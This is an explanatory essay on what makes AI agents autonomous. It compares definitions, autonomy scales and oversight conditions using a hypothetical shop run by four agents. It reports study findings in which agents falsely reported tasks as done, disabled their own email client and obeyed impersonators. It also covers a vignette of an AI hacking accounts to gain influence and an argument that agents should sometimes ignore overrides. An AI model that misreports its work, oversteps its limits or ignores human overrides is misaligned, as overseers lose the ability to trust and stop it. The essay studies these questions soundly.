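# Can AI agents be called autonomous when they talk freely to one another and act without human oversight?

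## The question and the senses of "autonomous"

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Developers build a general-purpose AI agent by connecting a broadly capable model to tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a programming environment. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write language from vast amounts of text. The agent can then do many kinds of task that take many steps, such as comparing suppliers or repairing a website. Such agents increasingly act without a person checking each step, and many can send messages to one another. Whether that makes them autonomous depends on which of several meanings of the word is used.

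Researchers and companies have not settled on a definition of "agent" either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's description of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording emphasises the user who gets the result, while Anthropic's emphasises who directs the work. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, counts around ten definitions in a single report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic and technology policy. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, most of those definitions share three features: autonomy, objectives and outputs. The word "autonomy" has long been used loosely in this field. Luck,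 d'Inverno and Munroe's *Autonomy*, from the older literature on software agents, describes it as "one of the most used but least operationalised words" there.

Human oversight is the check that people keep on what an agent does. They may approve each action before the agent takes it, review its decisions afterwards, or only hold the power to stop it. An agent is independent of oversight to the degree that people do not review or approve its actions and cannot stop it. Retained authority is a person's or organisation's continuing right to direct the agent or take its task away, whether or not anyone uses that right. An agent can therefore run for weeks without review while somebody still has authority over it. Several published scales grade these arrangements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the grade as a decision for developers, separate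 from the agent's capability.

A communication permission sets what an agent may send to other agents and receive from them. When people say that agents talk freely, they mean that this permission is very wide, so any agent may write to any other at any time about anything. The permission is distinct from the messages agents send and from influence, which is a change in an agent's beliefs, goals or actions caused by another agent's message. An agent with unlimited permission might go a month without receiving a message that changes what it does.

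The shop example is a hypothetical case to which the definitions can be applied. The owner of a small online shop hands it over to four AI agents for a month. One sets prices, one orders stock, one buys advertising and one answers customers. The agents can message each other freely, and nobody reads their messages or reviews their decisions. The owner has set profit as their aim and can switch them off at any time, but leaves them running.

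### Two conditions in one question

The question combines a condition about the agents' relation to people, that they act without human oversight, with one about their relation to each other, that they talk freely. The two conditions may not support the same answer.

Suppose the shop's stock agent writes to the pricing agent that the warehouse is full of umbrellas and their price must go down by 30 percent, and the pricing agent makes the cut. No human took part in the decision, but the pricing agent may not have made it either. If it looked at the stock figures, weighed the lost margin and agreed, it seems fair to say that it decided. If it carries out whatever the stock agent writes, the stock agent directs it much as a hands-on owner would have done. Someone who considers only whether a human was involved will still call the pricing agent autonomous, but someone who considers the stock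 agent's control over it may not.

Communication can also make a group of agents more independent of people. Four agents that can consult one another have less reason to take a problem to the owner, but each may come to depend more on the others. The answer then depends on whether "autonomous" describes each agent or the group.

### The definitions in use and an older sense

In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a definition of autonomous software agents that researchers still cite. Such agents work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have at least some control over their actions and internal state. The words "or others" require independence from more than just people, so on a quick reading, an agent that takes instructions from another agent fails the test.

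That reading is probably too hasty. Wooldridge and Jennings listed four properties of an agent, including both autonomy and social ability, the capacity to interact with other agents in a shared language. They would hardly have included both if talking to other agents ruled out autonomy. The definition also refers only to "direct" intervention, such as rewriting another agent's memory or issuing commands from its account. The recipient of a message must still act on it before anything happens, at least if the recipient has the control over its own actions that the second half of the definition requires. Under this definition, then, agents can communicate freely and still be autonomous as long as messages do not work like commands. Whether they do is an empirical question about the particular agents.

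The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar for autonomy. Article 3(1), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", among other features. *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, explains in the European Commission's online text that this means AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. Because this requires only some independence, and only from humans, an agent that took every instruction from another agent would still meet it.

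*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published by the OECD in February 2026, separates AI agents from agentic AI. In the OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents are systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy". Agentic AI generally means "multiple co-ordinated AI agents" that divide up a task, pursue complex objectives autonomously over long periods and need little human supervision. Communication is part of what makes such a system agentic, since agents could hardly co-ordinate without exchanging anything. According to PPC Land, the paper also distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt a strategy. A thermostat, for example, can have autonomy in this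 sense without having agency.

The legal paper *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats other agents similarly. Its proposed definition of agentic AI lists "tools, external systems, and other agents" together as the means through which a system acts. This makes other agents resources, like a calculator or a database, and leaves out the possibility that they might steer the system. Under the definition, the system also adapts to human feedback and stays within prescribed instructions, so its autonomy is fairly closely supervised.

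*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989:2022) defines "autonomous" far more strictly. Clause 3.1.5 reserves the word for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and "without external intervention, control or oversight". The standard uses "automated" for a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and its definition of an AI agent begins with "automated entity". It calls the opposite of autonomy "heteronomy", which means operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. Under these definitions, an agent that pursues a fixed goal for a year with nobody watching is automated, and it becomes autonomous when it can change that goal or the kind of work it is for.

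In philosophy, autonomy means self-government. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "law". An autonomous being gives itself its own law, an idea that Kant put at the centre of his ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes how modern thought puts moral weight on a person's ability to govern herself in this sense, though even people do not always achieve such autonomy.

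Engineers usually draw the line between automation and autonomy in a different place from ISO/IEC. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) draws it at the ability to cope with the unforeseen. A washing machine is automated because it goes through the same steps in the same order. The paper's example of full autonomy is spacecraft software that monitors the craft's condition, detects when it deteriorates and does whatever is necessary to keep the craft working, without help from the ground. Choosing the means is enough for autonomy in this sense, but the software never changes its goal, so it is only automated by the ISO/IEC definition.

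### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to handle once we specify what an agent is autonomous about and from whom. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that autonomy is a relational concept. Just as a person is always taller than someone, an agent on this view is always autonomous from someone, about something. Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone later expressed this as "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the agent, μ is a goal or a matter for decision, and y is another party. For example, a delivery drone whose operator supplies the destination is autonomous with respect to the operator about the route but not about the destination.

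The drone also illustrates Castelfranchi's distinction between two kinds of autonomy from others. Executive autonomy is freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. Motivational autonomy, or goal independence in plainer terms, is having, choosing or revising goals that are not simply another party's. The shop's agents plainly have executive autonomy, but it is much less clear whether they have any goal independence, because the owner chose profit as their goal before the month began.

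Aviation shows why a system has to be autonomous about something. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, a better one plots a route around obstacles, and some aircraft land themselves, but people still do the refuelling. According to the University of Queensland page, there is no clear point at which the aircraft as a whole becomes autonomous, only an agreement about which functions are critical. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* makes the same point for control engineering: a system is always autonomous with respect to certain goals.

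Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, added a fourth term, the context. In their definition, agent X is autonomous with respect to Y for p in context C if, in C, Y does not impose X's behaviour regarding p. They used the "vowels" scheme from multi-agent research to sort the possible Ys into five types: agent, environment, interaction, organisation and user.

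- *The user.* The shop's pricing agent is autonomous from the owner about each day's prices, because the owner does not impose them. It is not autonomous from the owner about the aim of making a profit.
- *Other agents.* This is social autonomy. The pricing agent has it about umbrellas if the stock agent cannot impose the umbrella price.
- *Norms.* These are the rules of an organisation, such as a refund limit of 50 euros. If the shop's software blocks larger refunds, the customer agent has no autonomy from the limit. If the limit is only a line in its instructions, it has some.
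- *The environment.* A program that copies a rival's price the moment it changes is not autonomous from that price. An agent that notes the change, considers it and perhaps does nothing is.
- *Itself.* This relation is the odd one, since nothing outside the agent does the imposing. A natural reading is that the agent's own construction must leave it more than one course of action to choose from.

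The definition's main weakness is the word "impose". Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, found the definition useful as common sense but objected that "context", p and "imposed" all lack a precise meaning. They proposed a replacement based on data access, in which agent B controls agent A in a given context if B can write to every data source that A reads in that context. A is relatively autonomous if no single agent can do this, and absolutely autonomous if no group of agents can do it even by pooling their access.

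An advantage of this test is that someone could check it. The pricing agent reads messages from the other agents in the shop, but it also reads rival shops' prices and the record of what customers bought, which no other agent in the shop writes. By this test it is absolutely autonomous in its context, however many messages it receives. That seems too generous, because an agent that writes only one in ten of its sources can still determine every price if the pricing agent always follows that source. The data test establishes that an agent has other information, but not that the agent uses it.

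Nowostawski and Purvis also argued that computational agents can never be truly autonomous, because an agent free of every outside influence would be useless, unable to learn from anything or adjust to new circumstances. They rejected the environment relation on related grounds, since everything an agent reads, including its user and the other agents, is part of its environment. One can accept the practical point without accepting their whole argument. No competent agent or person could meet a standard of autonomy that they would fail as soon as a message changed their mind. The sensible complaint against the pricing agent in the umbrella case was that it might have had no way to decide otherwise, and the number of messages is irrelevant to that complaint.

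### The definitions applied to the shop

Each definition gives an answer for the shop. The answers below assume that the four agents can freely choose how to pursue profit and that nothing in their set-up lets them replace it with another aim.

| Definition | Are the shop's agents autonomous? | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Yes towards the owner; towards each other, only if messages do not act as commands | "direct intervention", "or others" |
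| EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of the recital | Yes, each agent | "some degree", "human" |
| OECD, AI agents, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* | Yes, each agent | "a degree" |
| OECD, agentic AI, in the same summary | Yes, the four as one system | "multiple", "co-ordinated" |
| *Mind the Gap* | Probably yes, though nobody gives the agents feedback during the month | "minimal human intervention" |
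| ISO/IEC | No; they are automated | "goal" |
| Philosophical self-government | No | "own law" |
| Carabelea and colleagues | Yes from the owner about prices, no from the owner about the aim, open as regards each other | "impose" |

The agents are clearly autonomous under definitions that require only limited independence from people, because they act without human oversight. The definitions under which they are clearly not autonomous all exclude them because their goal is fixed. No definition in the table excludes them merely because they talk to one another. Only two could exclude them because of communication, and that depends on what the messages do, which permission to send them does not settle. Some views outside the table are stricter, and the engineering standard for self-driving vehicles does not apply the word "autonomous" to systems that depend on communication with outside parties.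 For general-purpose agents, though, free communication matters mostly under definitions between the lenient and strict ones.

The ISO/IEC answer is less secure than it looks in the table, because the clause depends on what a system is capable of. If the four agents could in practice drift from selling umbrellas to selling customer data, with nobody there to notice, they would be able to modify their intended domain of use. An engineer could then argue that a month without review had made them autonomous in the strict sense too. However, the owner's off switch is a form of external control, and under the standard a system that operates under the constraint of external control is heteronomous. How much an unused switch constrains the agents is open to dispute. Boissier and colleagues, drawing on a report by the US Defense Science Board, hold that a human operator supervises every autonomous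 system at some level. If so, it is normal for people to keep authority over autonomous systems, and the off switch is no reason to avoid the word.

### What hangs on the label

The meaning of "autonomous" matters most obviously for the scope of laws and contracts. In the EU, the word "autonomy" is part of the definition that decides whether the AI Act applies at all, but an owner would have little hope of escaping the Act by showing that the agents were not really autonomous. "Some degree" of independence is enough, and the recital names the capability to infer, meaning to derive outputs or models from inputs, as a key characteristic of AI systems. The Act excludes software that automatically carries out rules defined only by people, such as a shop's program that marks down every item by 5 percent after a week on the shelf. That exclusion would not apply to four agents built on language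 models, however much each relied on the others.

The AI Act describes AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy, while the corresponding note in the ISO/IEC standard describes them as operating with varying levels of automation. An engineer who follows the standard can correctly write in a technical file that the shop's agents are not autonomous. A lawyer who reads that sentence with the Act in mind will take it to mean that people are involved in the agents' decisions, which is false. Anyone who uses "autonomous" in a document with legal effect would do well to say which definition applies, or to avoid the word and state who reviews what.

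Responsibility is also at stake. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran experiments on how ordinary people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system. They asked lay people because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. English-speaking participants from the United Kingdom and the United States read a short story online in which a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts, and people lose money. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

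In the first study, 50 people read a version in which the user asks the AI to make money and the AI chooses to do it by hacking. They rated the AI higher than the user both for causing the harm (80.4 against 42.2) and for blame (78.4 against 45). They also thought the losses would have been much less likely without the AI (16.1) than without the user (38.3).

The second study varied how much the AI decided. At low agency, the user tells the AI to make money and to do it by hacking. At medium agency, as in the first study, the user sets the goal and the AI finds the means. At high agency, the AI chooses both the goal and the means. It concludes that money would increase its influence in society and hacks the accounts to get some. Each participant read one version. The average ratings are below, with the AI's first and the user's second.

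| Version of the story | Caused the harm | Deserves blame | Could have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: user sets goal and means | 62.2 / 82 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81 |
| Medium: user sets goal, AI sets means | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 |
| High: AI sets goal and means | 78.1 / 48 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

Within each version, the gap between AI and user is statistically significant on all three measures. The reported group sizes (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162, but the paper reports 159 recruits. This discrepancy is too small to matter for gaps of 20 or 30 points. The ratings reverse between low and medium agency, with participants assigning most of the responsibility to the AI instead of the user. Almost nothing changes between medium and high agency, and Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in how much participants saw the AI as the cause.

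The flip can't be attributed to autonomy alone, because when the AI gains the choice of means, the user also stops asking for a crime and asks for something innocent. In the first study's written explanations, 20 percent of responses mentioned autonomy, 18 percent the breaking of a norm and 26 percent intent or foresight, which suggests that participants had all of these in mind. The step from medium to high autonomy is a better comparison, since the user is innocent in both stories and the AI gains the choice of goal. The ratings did not measurably change at that step, so for these participants executive autonomy was enough to make the AI the main culprit, without the goal independence that the ISO/IEC definition requires.

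The shop's agents are in the medium position. These results suggest that if the advertising agent committed fraud to increase profit, most people would hold it more responsible than the owner, who had asked only for profit. However, they would judge a human employee differently. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the human did exactly what the AI had done in the original story. When the AI's developer was added to the chain, participants rated the developer as highly causal despite the distance from the harm. This reduced the share they attributed to the user but did not change the AI's share.

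## Judging independence from human oversight

"Without human oversight" can describe four different conditions. People who disagree about whether an agent is independent often have different ones in mind.

| Condition | What it means | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves each action | The agent acts without waiting for a person's consent | Holds all month |
| Nobody watches | No person reads the agent's messages or checks its decisions | Holds all month |
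| Nobody has the right to direct it | No person or organisation may change its task or withdraw it | Does not hold, because the owner keeps that authority |
| Nobody is able to stop it | No person could in fact halt it | Does not hold, because the owner has an off switch |

One of these conditions can easily hold without another. A manager might approve every supplier order but never look at anything else the agents do. A company that hosts the shop's software could cut it off but has no right to set the shop's prices. An owner who has lost the password still has the right to direct the agents but can't stop them.

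The month's records would show whether anyone approved or watched what the agents did. They would not show whether anyone had authority or the power to stop an agent if nobody used those powers that month. Most of the disagreement about the shop is about how much these unused powers count.

### The unused off switch

Political philosophers have long argued about the same problem in relation to people. On one view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with what she does. Philosophical republicans think freedom requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their idea of liberty as non-domination, or "independence from arbitrary power". In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) takes the slave in Roman thought as the model of someone who lacks this independence, however much latitude the master allows. Even if the master gives no orders for years, the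 slave still acts only with the master's permission.

In a conversation with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit gave the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists were therefore still subject to Parliament's will, even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

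The shop's owner is a kindly master of this sort, who interfered with none of the agents' decisions that month but could have switched them off on a whim at any time. The agents were therefore independent of the owner in those decisions if independence means freedom from interference, but not if it means freedom from another's power to interfere.

There is a good case for the more lenient answer. The reason umbrellas became 30 percent cheaper can be found in the stock figures and the agents' messages, and the switch plays no part in it. If every unused power counted against independence, very little would be independent, since the hosting company, the payment provider and the electricity supplier could also stop the shop. We also say that an experienced human buyer works independently, even though their employer can dismiss them.

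The case for the stricter answer starts with two shops that have identical records for the month, but only one has an off switch. If an agent in the shop without a switch began selling below cost, it would continue until the money ran out, so an insurer should charge that shop a higher premium. The owner's power to shut agents down can also affect their behavior when nobody uses it. If the agents' instructions mention this power, an agent might choose cautious prices to avoid being shut down.

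Pettit's theory is about people, for whom living at another's mercy is a wrong. His distinction can be applied to software without claiming that anyone wrongs the software. The word "arbitrary" needs some care, because a regulator who may close a shop only for fraud has a much more limited power than an owner who may close it for any reason. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that republicans give to non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do, but someone who agrees with him can still find the distinction useful for describing an agent's position.

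The shop's agents seem best described as unsupervised but not independent of the owner. They worked without supervision during the month, but the arrangement would end if the owner decided against it.

### Grading by what the user still does

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's scale, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. In their worked example, the model and tools stay the same at every level, and the user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

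- *Operator (level 1).* The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a report, and does nothing without the user's say-so.
- *Collaborator (level 2).* User and agent divide the work between them. The user can rewrite the agent's plan and take over its part at any moment.
- *Consultant (level 3).* The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
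- *Approver (level 4).* The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- *Observer (level 5).* The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs, and the only control is an emergency off switch.

Even at the top of this scale, people can still watch the agent and stop it. The scale has no separate level for an agent that nobody can stop. The shop's agents are at level 5 if the switch is the owner's only control. If the software held every order above 10,000 euros until the owner approved it, they would be at level 4, even in a month without such an order, because the level depends on the system's design.

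The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines the user on this scale as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. These roles stay the same if the medical agent replies with a question, because the medical agent did not make the initial request.

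Under this rule, an agent can be placed at a modest level of autonomy without any human oversight. Suppose the shop's stock agent asks the pricing agent for a round of price cuts and then approves each one. The pricing agent is now at level 4, with an approver above it, though no human has been involved. A modest level on this scale is therefore evidence of human oversight only if someone has traced the requests back to a person.

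The essay also predicts that agents in a system made up entirely of level 5 agents may communicate very little, which would make the system hard to steer, debug and audit. This prediction is compatible with unsupervised agents that talk all day if an agent can have different levels towards different users. The shop's agents could then be at level 5 towards the owner and work with one another as collaborators at level 2.

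Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement it needed to pass determines its level. This test fits rather badly with their own definition, which is based on how much user involvement the developers planned for rather than how much help the agent needs. An agent built to consult its user, but able to carry on sensibly when no answer comes, would pass alone and count as level 5.

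### Grading by what the agent can do

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the engineering levels for self-driving vehicles to agents in general. The levels grade how far an agent can act without direction or control from its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task by itself, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 agent does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it otherwise. An A.5 agent can perform all tasks "without oversight or control".

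A.5 could describe either an agent that would manage without oversight, even if its owner watches it all day, or one that has no overseer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's comments favour the second reading. They consider full autonomy undesirable because it entails the loss of the principal's control, and they make an exception only for systems with contained effects, robust alignment and significantly limited capabilities. On that reading, the shop's agents fall below A.5 because they have an off switch, although an off switch is compatible with the highest level of the user-role scale.

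They also distinguish autonomy from efficacy, an agent's power to affect its surroundings. A program that only recommends trades and one that executes trades worth millions might both run without oversight, but an unnoticed mistake by the second would be far more expensive.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the levels for vehicles, but looks at how far an agent makes decisions independently of a human teammate. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions is at L0, and a grammar checker that suggests corrections is at L1. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles is at L2. An L3 agent has full autonomy under some conditions and must decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent has full autonomy continuously,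 but a human can override it, like a warehouse robot whose supervisors can redirect it. An L5 agent works under all conditions and doesn't require human oversight.

Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to have the skill to recognise the limits of its own competence and hand back control at the right moment. Developers can't give an agent that skill by removing human controls, although they can raise it to level 5 on the user-role scale by removing every control except the off switch.

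One agent can therefore receive three very different grades. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the shop's umbrellas because the handles splinter. The pricing agent detects only the drop in sales, so it cuts the price to clear the stock. It is good at everyday pricing, but it does not identify this decision as one for the owner.

| Scale | Grade of the pricing agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knight First Amendment Institute | Level 5 | The owner's only control is the off switch |
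| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It sets most prices alone but needs the owner for a critical decision such as a recall |
| Mirsky | L2 | It does a well-defined task alone but does not recognise when to hand it back |

Depending on which grade they cite, people could truthfully call this agent fully autonomous or barely autonomous. The grades are more informative together than any one of them is alone. For example, an agent with a high grade for working without its user present and a low grade for knowing its limits needs oversight that it isn't getting.

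### The right to revoke

None of these scales depends mainly on who has the right to direct the agent, but for Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, this alone decides whether an agent is autonomous. Ferreira calls this right a mandate, a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. It covers the task's goals, scope, duration, acceptable risk and constraints. An agent is either autonomous or delegated, with no degrees in between. If J<sub>t</sub> is the mandate in force at time t, the agent is autonomous when J<sub>t</sub> = ∅, meaning that nobody holds a mandate over it, and delegated when J<sub>t</sub> ≠ ∅.

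This test applies only to agents. Ferreira requires an agent to have standing intentions, perceive its situation, sense how much the situation matters, choose within constraints, and revise after feedback. A thermostat has a minimal mandate, because the person who sets the temperature gives it a task and can cancel it. But it can't weigh how much anything matters, so Ferreira classes it as a delegated system, not an agent.

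An agent can be autonomous even if somebody else built its goals into it, as long as nobody kept authority over how it pursues them. Ownership also does not determine whether an agent is autonomous. In Ferreira's terms, the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while the principal has authority over what it may do. These can be separate parties, as when a software vendor runs an agent but a customer decides what it may do.

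The shop's agents are delegated, because the owner gave them the aim of profit and can take it back. Messages between them don't change this, because an agent that passes part of its task to another can't pass on more authority than it had. The owner's mandate therefore limits all four agents.

Suppose instead that the shop's owner formally gives up any say over the agents but still runs the server and could shut it down. The agents remain dependent by Pettit's test, because the owner keeps that power, but are autonomous by Ferreira's, because the power to shut something down comes with ownership and is not a mandate.

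The criterion can also make an agent autonomous by accident. The owner handed over the shop for a month. If the owner forgets about it and the agents keep trading into a second month, the mandate has arguably expired, and the agents have become autonomous without changing their behavior. Ferreira's account at least assigns responsibility in such a case, because it makes the current owner responsible when no principal holds a mandate.

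One objection to this account is that it makes almost no deployed agent autonomous, because people deploy agents to get something done for them and keep the right to change their minds. Ferreira accepts this, and counts a self-driving car as delegated if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is also delegated. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. A definition that excludes such cars but includes a game-playing program is far from ordinary usage. It also puts an agent whose owner approves every step in the same class as one that nobody has checked for a month.

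Ferreira replies that operating without help is a behaviour that both delegated and autonomous agents can show. A delegated agent may even start work without being instructed to. We can still call the car self-sufficient, and calling it "delegated" adds that it answers to somebody.

This reply is convincing about responsibility, which depends more on who could have withdrawn the task than on how often they checked on it. It is less helpful for judging how closely people supervise an agent, which also requires one of the scales. The game example is also weaker than it looks, because researchers normally choose winning as the program's goal and can change it later. If setting a thermostat creates a mandate, it is hard to see why choosing a program's goal does not. Ferreira could answer that a goal built in at the start creates no mandate unless somebody keeps authority over its pursuit. But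 researchers seldom give up that authority completely, so few agents, if any, may count as autonomous.

### Oversight in practice

The freedom an agent is given may differ greatly from the freedom it uses. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents this in a laboratory study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a handful of agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. The agents ran day and night on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. They had email accounts and unrestricted access to the command line, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. They could also act unprompted, because the software woke them every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and they could schedule tasks for particular times.

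The agents very rarely used these mechanisms to pursue a goal by themselves. Humans initiated most of their actions and provided most of the high-level direction. The agents tended to ask for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its operators had told it to act autonomously. Most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. One exception was an agent that spent several hours setting up an email service, comparing providers and correcting its own mistaken assumptions.

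Shapira and colleagues placed their agents at Mirsky's L2. The agents could send email and manage files alone, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. They often got stuck and waited for help instead of noticing the limit in advance and handing the task over.

Technical faults explain part of this. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an update during the study fixed some of the problems. Even then, the agents did not start using them to work towards goals without explicit instructions. The study was exploratory and used models from early 2026, so we can't infer from it how much supervision a typical commercial agent gets, and newer agents may need less help. Still, anyone who had seen only these agents' permissions would have guessed that they were far more independent than they were.

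Counting how often humans intervene would overstate how much oversight an agent gets, because not all human involvement is oversight. In the study, some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and they were vulnerable to people who pretended to be the owner. A stranger who talks an agent into revealing private emails is directing it but has no right to do so.

### Neglect and nominal control

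One common mistake is to treat neglect as independence. The shop's owner did not look at the agents for a month, but this does not show that they had become independent. The records would be the same whether the owner had forgotten the agents or would have stepped in within the hour if sales had collapsed. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what would have happened if something had gone wrong. An owner who says after a disaster that the agents were autonomous may only be describing a failure to check on them.

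The opposite mistake is to assume that a person with the formal right to stop an agent can do so in practice. That person must also notice that something is wrong, recognize that it is time to act, and have a control that works. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted their reports. In one case, an agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. An owner who read only the agents' reports would have seen no reason to intervene.

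Users may also misunderstand when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that users who have lost interest may approve whatever appears on the screen, and that an agent whose aims conflict with theirs could gradually persuade them to accept riskier actions.

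Some controls work only if the agent cooperates. Mirsky argues that agents should sometimes disobey, like a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. At L4, this could mean that a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That may well be the right thing to do, but an override that the agent can decide to ignore doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Cutting off the electricity is more dependable because it works whether or not the agent cooperates.

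The shop's owner can switch the agents off but gets no warning when something goes wrong. If the customer agent starts promising refunds that the shop can't afford, the owner won't find out until the end of the month, when the promises are already binding. Nobody could stop the agents in time to prevent that kind of failure, whatever the table of conditions suggests. A daily message about refunds would give the owner more control than a second off switch. The owner can also test the existing switch by pausing the pricing agent for an hour and checking whether prices stop changing.

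## Judging independence of goals

Whether an agent's goals are its own is a separate question from whether anyone oversees it. If the shop's off switch broke and the owner never came back, the four agents would be free of human oversight in every sense, yet they might keep trying to make a profit for years because the owner once told them to. Removing a supervisor removes a check on what an agent does but doesn't change its goal. Independence of goals is also harder to judge than oversight, because a list of approvals, logs and switches contains no information about it.

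### Executing orders and having motives

In Castelfranchi's terms, the surveyor plainly has executive autonomy, but nothing in the story shows that the map is her own goal. *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012) calls an agent with its own goals "self-interested", a term that is easy to misread.

In his lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) insisted that self-motivated does not mean selfish, because an agent can adopt another's goal and remain autonomous. He defined this kind of adoption as follows. Agent x adopts goal p from y if x has p because it believes that y has p, and keeps p only as long as it believes this.

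The definition suggests a test for the shop, which is to tell the agents credibly that the owner no longer wants the money. They should then stop pursuing profit if they adopted that aim from the owner, and continue if it is their own. Continuing would not prove that the aim is their own, however. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees after the family has moved out, even though the family chose that temperature.

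In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno set a test that looks stricter, calling an agent autonomous only if it generates its goals from its own motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that does not derive from anything further, while a goal is a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

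Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe build a classification on this idea. In it, anything that serves somebody's goal is an agent, so a knife is an agent while someone cuts a steak with it. But if every agent got its goals from another, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and these are the autonomous ones. Formally, an agent has a non-empty set of goals, and an autonomous agent also has a non-empty set of motivations.

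Each motivation is a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength and b is whether that strength is fixed. A robot's hunger for electricity might be ⟨hunger, 0.2, false⟩ after charging, with its strength rising to 0.9 by evening. In a simple design, the agent acts on its strongest motivation and chooses from a store of known goals the one that would best satisfy its motivations. This kind of autonomy does not come in degrees or require self-sufficiency. An autonomous agent may depend on others and even agree to obey them if that serves its motivations.

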